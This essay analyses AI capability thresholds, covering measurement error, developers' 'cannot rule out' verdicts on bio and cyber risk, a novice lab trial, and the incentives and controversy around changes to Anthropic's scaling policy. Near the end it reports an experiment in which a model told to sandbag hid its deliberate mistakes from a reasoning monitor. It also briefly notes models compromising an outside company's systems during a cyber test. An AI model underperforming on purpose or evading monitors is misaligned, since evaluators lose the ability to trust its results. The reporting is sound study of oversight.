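Outside experts haven't settled the matter either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and allow for uncertainty. They reached no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold. The options included threat models, experiments on how much AI helps people, and estimates of acceptable risk. They were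 also unsure how many tiers there should be. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, but some participants volunteered doubts.

AI thresholds are somewhat better founded than the cut-off for depression, because developers start from an outcome they want to prevent. They still set the exact threshold largely by judgement.

### Mistakes that cost months

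A wrong classification has different consequences in psychiatry and in AI. Doctors classify many patients at about the same time, and a patient with four symptoms may stay at four, get worse or recover. If a doctor wrongly places a patient below the cut-off, the mistake may never be corrected. AI models cross a threshold one after another, nearly always upward. If a developer wrongly places one model below the threshold, a later and more capable model will probably be clearly above it, so the mistake mostly delays the safeguards.

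A developer can therefore express measurement error as time. If an index rises steadily by g points per year, an error of x points equals 12x/g months of growth. If time horizons double every D months, an error by a factor of F equals D × log₂F months of growth.

The table applies these formulas to three published uncertainties. One comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which examines METR's assumption that it knows exactly how long each task takes a person. If the task times are all off by as much as the time individual people take typically differs, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3.

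| Measurement | Possible error | Growth rate | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index | 2.5 points too high or 4.4 too low | 15 points a year | 2.0 or 3.5 |
| All METR horizons, if human times are biased | Factor of 2.3 either way | Doubling every 3.6 months | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours | True value between 5.3 and 66 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | 4.2 if too high, 8.9 if too low |

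Errors in measuring general ability tend to equal a few months of progress, and up to nine months in the worst case here. No developer has published a conversion from these scores to its weapons thresholds, so the errors for dangerous abilities could equal more months.

Whether a lag of a few months is tolerable depends on who has access to the model. If a developer releases a new model every two or three months, a four-month error could mean that one or two models reach the public without the safeguards they need. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a bias in the human times would make the developer late by about the same amount at each new threshold, even though its estimate of the overall pace was right.

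Faster growth shortens these errors. dprkay reads the recent trend on Anthropic's index as 29 points a year, and at that rate a difference of 1.6 or 1.7 points amounts to three weeks. But faster growth also leaves less time to prepare. A developer that starts building safeguards when its best model is 3 points below a threshold has about ten weeks before the model reaches it at 15 points a year, and about five weeks at 29.

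Mistakes about whether a model has crossed a threshold don't always correct themselves. If progress stopped just above a threshold, a developer could go on misjudging its models indefinitely, just as a doctor can keep misjudging a patient whose symptoms don't change. If a developer publishes a model's weights because it wrongly believes the model is below the threshold, it can't take them back after discovering the mistake from a later model.

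## What have developers done when a model was close to a threshold?

If dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily, developers will often have a model close to a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one between May and August 2025, in every case because of the model's knowledge of biological or similar weapons. None of the three could establish whether its model had crossed the threshold, but all three added safeguards.

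### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, after testing both against a threshold in its policy. The policy at the time required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group's plans, 42% to plans written with Sonnet 4, and 63% to plans written with Opus 4, which was 2.53 times the control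 group's score. Anthropic concluded that the risk would remain acceptable if a model multiplied the score by up to 2.8, and would increase significantly at a factor of 5 or more.

The result for Opus 4 was below the lower line, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That was reasonable, because the figures are very rough. The card gives a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, so the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's lines. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of 0.8 to 4.4, so this trial alone can't have ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 either.

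Nor could the trial easily have shown that a model was dangerous. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have multiplied the score by only 4, so no model could have reached the upper line. (Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was out of reach too.)

The other tests gave mixed results. For two sets of longer virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% put a model clearly under the threshold, a score above 80% put it clearly over, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both, with 55% and 64%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, both models beat the experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Specialists at Deloitte who questioned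 Opus 4 over three days thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. It wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively crossed the threshold, but that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". The protections included automated filters on what users asked and what the model answered, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights.

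The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to apply them to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they became compulsory and to start learning how to improve them. It reserved the right to turn them off if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it had been improving them ever since.

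Anthropic did not estimate how likely it was that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold. It shared some test thresholds and results only with outside testers because they were sensitive. It also admitted that it didn't know how far help with a written plan would translate into help with a real weapon.

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, it beat 63%, the score that put a scientist in the top fifth, but not 80%, the score experts reached by consensus. Whether the model matched the experts therefore depended on which expert score OpenAI compared it with.

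OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI decided "to treat this launch as High capability", although it said "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that recent improvements might each look minor but together could push a model over the threshold. Anthropic had a similar worry about one of its biology tests, on which models were improving gradually, so it did not treat the results as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the next threshold up.

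After classifying the agent as High, OpenAI introduced a system to check all of its traffic for dangerous biology, and bans for users who tried to misuse it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. A colleague said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

OpenAI was less clear about security. Its framework requires High models to have security controls as well as protections against misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review from the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it met the High security standard. The review added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

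Two weeks later, on 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company ran its full set of evaluations because the model differed so much from its predecessors. Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier model on every multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed, but not consistently better. Google DeepMind concluded that the model would help with some stages of some routes to harm.

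Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has a table showing whether the model had reached each Critical Capability Level (CCL). The row for weapons says "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached", with a note that mitigations were already in place. All the other rows say "CCL not reached".

Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, a warning point below the full level, for both weapons and cyberattacks. The table says that the model had not reached the full level for cyberattacks, but whether it had done so for weapons remained an open question. Google DeepMind based its extra protections against weapons misuse on an internal safety case, and kept the details of the dangers it had considered private to avoid helping attackers. The open question made no difference to security, because the company already met the standard required for the full weapons level.

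### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it said it had found thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and used biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either.

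Passing these tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because they check for things a weapon-maker would need but that would not be enough. Google DeepMind explains that if a model can't answer its multiple-choice questions, it probably can't help much and can be ruled out, whereas correct answers show only that lack of knowledge is no longer the obstacle. Such a test is therefore of little use once models start to pass it. Virology questions that Anthropic gave Opus 4 had already reached that point, because the previous model had beaten the experts.

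More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological threat. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On one of those two, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model, which is a sensible precaution, but it means that Astra's pass on this test depends partly on counting refusals as correct.

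OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and said that laboratory studies might still change this. It begins the same chapter of the Astra card by saying that the model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, without mentioning there that this is a precaution. OpenAI had used nearly the same precautionary wording for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5, for which it repeated that it had no "definitive evidence". The classification has thus remained provisional through more than a year of new models.

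Anthropic was more definite in the same week. On 1 September 2026 it judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, whereas the other company said only that it would act as if its own model had reached the threshold. The companies were assessing different leading models and their thresholds are not identical, but they were asking much the same question.

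### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The obvious way out of the zone of ambiguity is to test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers had registered their analysis plan beforehand.

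The AI models made no significant difference. About four people (5.2%) in the group that used them completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, two groups of about 77 people would have had, by the usual approximation, less than a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of these differences was significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

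This is some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, which clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It also suggests that written tests exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 made people's plans about 2.5 times better, while any benefit in the laboratory seems to have been smaller. The two trials measured different things, but the contrast fits what OpenAI's specialists said about the need for practical skill.

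The trial does not show whether a determined group with months to spend would benefit more than novices with a few weeks. It was published in February 2026, about six months after the last participant finished. In 2025, the length of software tasks that AI models could handle was doubling roughly every 135 days, so by publication the best models could handle tasks perhaps two and a half times as long as the participants' models could. Progress in biology may have been slower. Still, Anthropic gives this kind of delay as a main reason why laboratory research hasn't resolved its uncertainty. It supported an extensive laboratory trial itself, found the results ambiguous, and noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

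A larger trial would give a narrower range, but it would probably take longer, so its results would describe an even older model. Developers could shorten the delay by reusing the same laboratory, tasks and graders for each new model. Even if each estimate was rough, they would learn whether the benefit was growing from one generation to the next.

### Astra crosses the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

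Doubts about whether a model can carry out cyberattacks are easier to settle, because a developer can watch it attack real software in isolation and check the result within days. OpenAI was unsure about Astra at first but reached a firm conclusion in less than four weeks.

On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The company had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

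Before it knew whether Astra met this definition, OpenAI tightened the security of the model's weights, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did inside the company for dangerous actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

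On 1 September OpenAI stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. So it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

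This is much stronger evidence than any developer has about biological weapons, since the model did the dangerous thing itself. OpenAI still had to interpret the threshold, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the expert tests covered two products. In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet. Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests are good evidence that it has the ability, but its failures in Irregular's tests suggest limits that a verdict of "Critical" doesn't show.

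OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The Critical rating doesn't account for all of this delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because other models had compromised an outside company's systems during a cyber test. It kept some larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

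On 3 September, two days after the formal verdict, OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The company added most of the extra protection after the statement of 7 August, when it knew only that it couldn't rule out the danger.

### Models judged to be below a threshold

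Anthropic also decided that two models close to its threshold for automated AI research, Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), were below it. The threshold at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic said that ruling this out had required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

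The system card for Opus 4.6 shows how subjective the process had become. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. People who use a model every day are well placed to notice what it can't do, but this panel was small and far from independent, and the survey measured their opinions of the model rather than its performance.

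The verdict became easier to reach for later models, even though they were more capable. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "is not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". By then the company had replaced the old threshold with the more demanding one described earlier, which a model meets only if it can replace all the research staff or double the pace of progress. A model could therefore be near the old threshold but still far from the new one. The change may well be an improvement, but someone who read only the verdicts might think the danger had receded.

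Anthropic has judged that none of its Mythos models crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but its confidence has varied. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic defined the threshold as functionally replacing the rare experts a group would need to develop a novel weapon, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short.

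These two positions are compatible, because a model can greatly help experts without replacing them. But reporting only that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold would leave out the most worrying part of the assessment.

In November 2026 Anthropic again found that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for work in those fields.

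Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research since the previous report. Outsiders comparing these verdicts over time could therefore be misled, because two models with the same verdict may have been judged against different thresholds.

Concluding that a model is below a threshold also requires assuming that it did its best in the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to detect such behaviour reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence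 that it held back in its real assessments, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

### "Cannot rule out" as a third class

As the table shows, developers have used a third class for models they can't place on either side of a threshold, although officially there are only two classes.

| Model | Danger | Developer's wording | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
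| Claude Sonnet 4 | Known weapons | "remained below" | Existing standard (ASL-2) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | "cannot clearly rule out" | Stricter standard (ASL-3), provisionally |
| ChatGPT agent | Known biological threats | "do not have definitive evidence" | Those for High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | "More evaluation needed" | Extra protections against misuse |
| Astra, 7 August | Cyberattacks | "cannot rule out" | Stricter controls, some work paused |
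| Astra, 1 September | Cyberattacks | "meets" | Those for Critical |

Developers generally protected models in the third class as if they had crossed the threshold. In the middle zone that Pauker and Kassirer proposed, a doctor should do another test before deciding on treatment, whereas AI developers apply safeguards first and continue testing. That is sensible when a safeguard costs little compared with the possible harm, because the cost-loss rule then calls for action even at a fairly low probability. Anthropic found that it could apply the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of the protections that more dangerous models would need.

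The third class has not always determined the safeguards, though. Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5 could help with novel weapons, and could have given a verdict of "cannot rule out", as it had for Opus 4. Instead, it judged the model to be below the threshold. Yet according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, the company introduced protective measures in response to both this finding and the finding that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons. The post argues that developers make many of their real decisions when a model is near a threshold but has not clearly crossed it.

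The third class, "cannot rule out", means that a developer doesn't have to call a doubtful model safe. A psychiatrist might recognise it as a way to fix a two-class system, since a doctor might also want to treat a patient who has four of the five symptoms required for a diagnosis. But the doctor knows how many symptoms the patient has, while "cannot rule out" can mean either that the model is close to the threshold or that the developer's tests were inconclusive.

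Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80 on an ideal test. One model scores 79, with a standard error of 2 points. Another scores 60, but on a much cruder test with a standard error of 15. The developer rules out that a model has reached the threshold only if it scores at least 1.645 standard errors below 80, which is about 76.7 for the first model and 55.3 for the second. Both models score too high for that, so both get the verdict "cannot rule out". Yet the first is almost certainly within a few points of the threshold, while the second is probably well below it.

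The developer should respond to the two models differently. It could learn a lot more about the second model from a better test, and might then withdraw the safeguards. It would learn little of use from a better test of the first, because even if that model is just below the threshold, its successor will probably be above it. A company that planned its next safeguards from the "cannot rule out" verdict alone would also not know whether it had weeks or a year before that happened.

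Developers sometimes describe how far a model is from a threshold, mostly when it is comfortably below it. Anthropic called Opus 4 "still far from" the next threshold up, and said that Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing the company's researchers. These phrases are informative, but nobody can use them to compare one company's "far" with another's, or to tell how much of the distance a new model has covered.

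Developers already publish some of the numbers needed to judge how close a model is to a threshold. Opus 4's factor of 2.53 was just short of 2.8. Astra scored 0.53 on a protein-design test, against OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 for Critical, and 0.42 on a test involving viruses, against a threshold of 0.75. Both thresholds are preliminary and rest partly on expert judgement, and OpenAI admits that the one for the virus test was difficult to set, so the gaps show only roughly how far Astra was from Critical. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 78% on a test of finding faults in AI research experiments, below the indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement, but does not give that threshold.

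## Does a fixed threshold discipline developers or tempt them to stay below it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold, using rules they wrote themselves, and each pays for the safeguards if it decides that a model has crossed. Supporters of fixed thresholds think that writing the rules in advance keeps a company honest when it faces that expense. Critics think a fixed threshold gives the company a reason to find that its model falls just short. Both can be true, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the company would lose by crossing.

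### Deciding before the model exists

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, calls promises of this kind if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards ready or delay the model.

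A company that commits to a threshold before the model exists makes its decision when no customers are waiting and no rival has just released something better. Karnofsky expected companies to work hard on the safeguards because missing a standard they had set themselves would be embarrassing. He also hoped governments would turn tested commitments into law. He says he never counted on companies voluntarily pausing for long.

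There is some evidence that fixed thresholds have disciplined developers. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's engineers had to build the filters into the live service and keep them cheap to run, while other staff negotiated with the firms that resell its models and dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Most of these people had other priorities, and he doubts they would have cooperated without a formal requirement.

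He is less sure that the effort was well directed, because the policy also led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network. He worries that more ordinary security work suffered. This account comes from insiders, and nobody can say what Anthropic would have built without the policy, but it is specific and includes the policy's drawbacks.

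Outsiders can also check a precise rule more easily than a vague one. The first version of Anthropic's policy required testing every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. A delay that short wouldn't have broken a promise to test "regularly". Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. However, it found both lapses itself, and it dealt with the delay by extending the interval to six months. A threshold is also harder for outsiders to check than a date, because they usually need the company's help to tell whether a model has crossed it.

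A fixed threshold may also prevent a company from approving a long series of small increases in risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who feared that moving away from all-or-nothing thresholds might have a "frog-boiling" effect, with danger rising slowly and no single moment that raises the alarm. If a company releases any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last, the risk could more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ = 2.14). A limit on total risk would eventually stop the series, provided the company didn't raise it.

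### What two points are worth

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a score of 80, and crossing it brings a burden of 100 units in safeguards and delay, so a model at 81 carries the full burden and a model at 79 carries none. Suppose the developer can also lower a score, by choosing tests that are easier to pass as safe or reading doubtful results generously, but each point lowered adds 15 units of effort and risk to its reputation.

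Reporting a score of 81 as 79 costs a developer 30 and saves 100. At 15 per point, reporting 79 is still worthwhile for a model that scores 85, where it costs 90, but not for one that scores 86, where it costs 105. A developer that cared only about these costs would therefore report every score from 80 to 85 as 79.

Now suppose that the cost of safeguards rises gradually instead, starting at a score of 60 and increasing by 5 for each point. A model at 80 still costs 100, but shading its score by a point saves only 5 and costs 15, so it never pays. (If shading were very easy, at less than 5 a point, it would pay for every model above 60.)

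The size of the jump matters too. If crossing the threshold cost 20 instead of 100, shading would benefit the developer only for a model at exactly 80. A modest requirement can therefore discipline a developer that would be tempted to stay below the threshold if the requirement were severe.

This can happen without anyone lying. In the earlier example, a model whose true score was 1 point above the threshold scored below it on 31% of tests. If the developer has three such tests with independent errors, the chance that the model scores below the threshold on at least one is 67% (1 − 0.69³). Staff who already believe their model is safe may sincerely conclude that the lowest score came from the best test.

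The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls rules with such jumps "bumpy". In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), he defines a law as smooth if a gradual change in its input leads to a gradual change in its output, and bumpy if a gradual change in input makes either no difference or a dramatic one. For example, a slightly careless driver may owe millions to the person he injures, while a driver who was a little more careful owes nothing. Kolber thinks the law is often bumpy where justice would favour smoothness, but he accepts that a bumpy rule can be justified, for instance because a smooth one would be expensive to administer.

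Much of Kolber's argument concerns fairness to people, which hardly applies to capability thresholds. Nobody wrongs a model by giving it stricter safeguards than a nearly identical one. But his point about incentives does apply, because developers can avoid the cost of stricter safeguards if their models stay below the threshold.

Economists can see the effects of that incentive in tax records. Pakistan's income tax used to apply a higher rate to a person's whole income once it passed a cut-off, so earning slightly more could leave somebody worse off. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) found large clusters of taxpayers just below these cut-offs, a pattern known as bunching. But most of the people just above a cut-off, who would have been better off earning less, didn't respond to the incentive.

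Who reports the number also matters. Emmanuel Saez (2010) found that self-employed Americans' reported incomes cluster around the level at which a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum. Employees, whose employers report their wages to the government, showed no such pattern. Developers that test their own models are in much the same position as the self-employed.

### Pressure to find a model below the line

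Karnofsky says Anthropic felt this temptation. Under the old policy, its higher thresholds for weapons and automated research seemed to require protecting model weights even from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then except to pause development, possibly for years, or slow it almost as much. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

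In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among Anthropic's main reasons for the rewrite. The claim deserves some weight, because companies rarely volunteer that they had a motive to misjudge their own products. But it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted, and he doesn't identify an assessment that the pressure altered.

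The threat of a pause also didn't make staff work harder on the stricter safeguards. Karnofsky says the urgency behind the ASL-3 protections had gone. The next standard was so daunting that staff seemed to have to choose between trying long shots, which would probably waste resources, and making ordinary improvements in the hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect soon. Anthropic notes that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible", according to RAND. Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The example above suggests why, since a company that can meet a requirement at moderate cost has less to gain from avoiding it.

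AI developers have issued far too few verdicts to test for bunching just below a threshold. Tax economists have large numbers of returns on a single scale, whereas developers' verdicts cover different thresholds, and developers seldom say how far a model was from the line. The known cases don't settle the matter either. In 2025 all three companies protected models that might have crossed a threshold as if they had, which is the opposite of bunching, but those protections were manageable for them. Anthropic later found Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons, but by then the rewrite had made crossing less burdensome.

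### A threshold with three definitions in five months

The rewrite and its later revisions changed what counts as crossing.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | One threshold for automated AI research replaces two; known and novel weapons become separate categories; radiological and nuclear weapons go; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings is new |
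| 3.1 | 2 April | Doubling the pace of progress means faster gains in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | A revised threshold for novel weapons, now based on whether a model could replace scarce experts |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Overall AI progress must speed up, so AI tools that merely offset a slowdown don't count |

In April, version 3.2 changed oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports.

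Each revision has a sensible explanation. Doubling researchers' productivity, for example, doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so readers of version 3.0 could reasonably have disagreed about what it required. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that the definitions have gone from simple statements to more specific ones. But the threshold for automated research had three definitions in less than five months, and Anthropic admits in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold while it is still working out how to define it.

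A company can also change what it must do once a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That may be right, but a developer can still avoid a threshold's full requirements in three ways. It can conclude that its model is below the threshold, move the threshold, or require less of models above it.

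Version 3.0 replaced the implied promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate with narrower promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match their overall protection, and delay if necessary. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

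The old promise had exceptions too. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised strong protection unless others failed to match it, but now it promises less unless others do more or it has a clear lead.

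Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements for the higher levels with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals with target dates, which it grades publicly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of the harder goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method that could find ways round Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so, and the company had been only moderately confident of success. This is limited evidence in favour of achievable goals, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

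### A broken promise or a bad one?

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy.

Mowshowitz also collects reactions from the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says that people who break promises should still answer for it. Another commenter, aysja, rejected the idea that this was a natural revision of a living document. I.M.J. McInnis argued that Anthropic shouldn't treat political will as beyond its control, and that if competition forces it to give up a safety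 measure, its leaders should say so loudly and call for a pause that covers everyone.

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the criticism spread beyond such forums. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause.

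Karnofsky replies that a rigid promise can force a company to do something that no longer makes sense. He thinks pausing alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, felt something like grief for the original policy but thinks its crisp thresholds distorted incentives and judgement. Thomas also concedes that employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have.

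Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive. They compare Anthropic's three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception, or drop it openly. The second would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it wasn't. They prefer the third, but warn that other companies may weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

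Even if the old promise was a bad one, Anthropic may have been wrong to break it so easily. The breach matters for every future threshold, because a fixed line disciplines a company only if moving it has serious consequences for the company. Habryka and Mowshowitz are trying to maintain those consequences by complaining.

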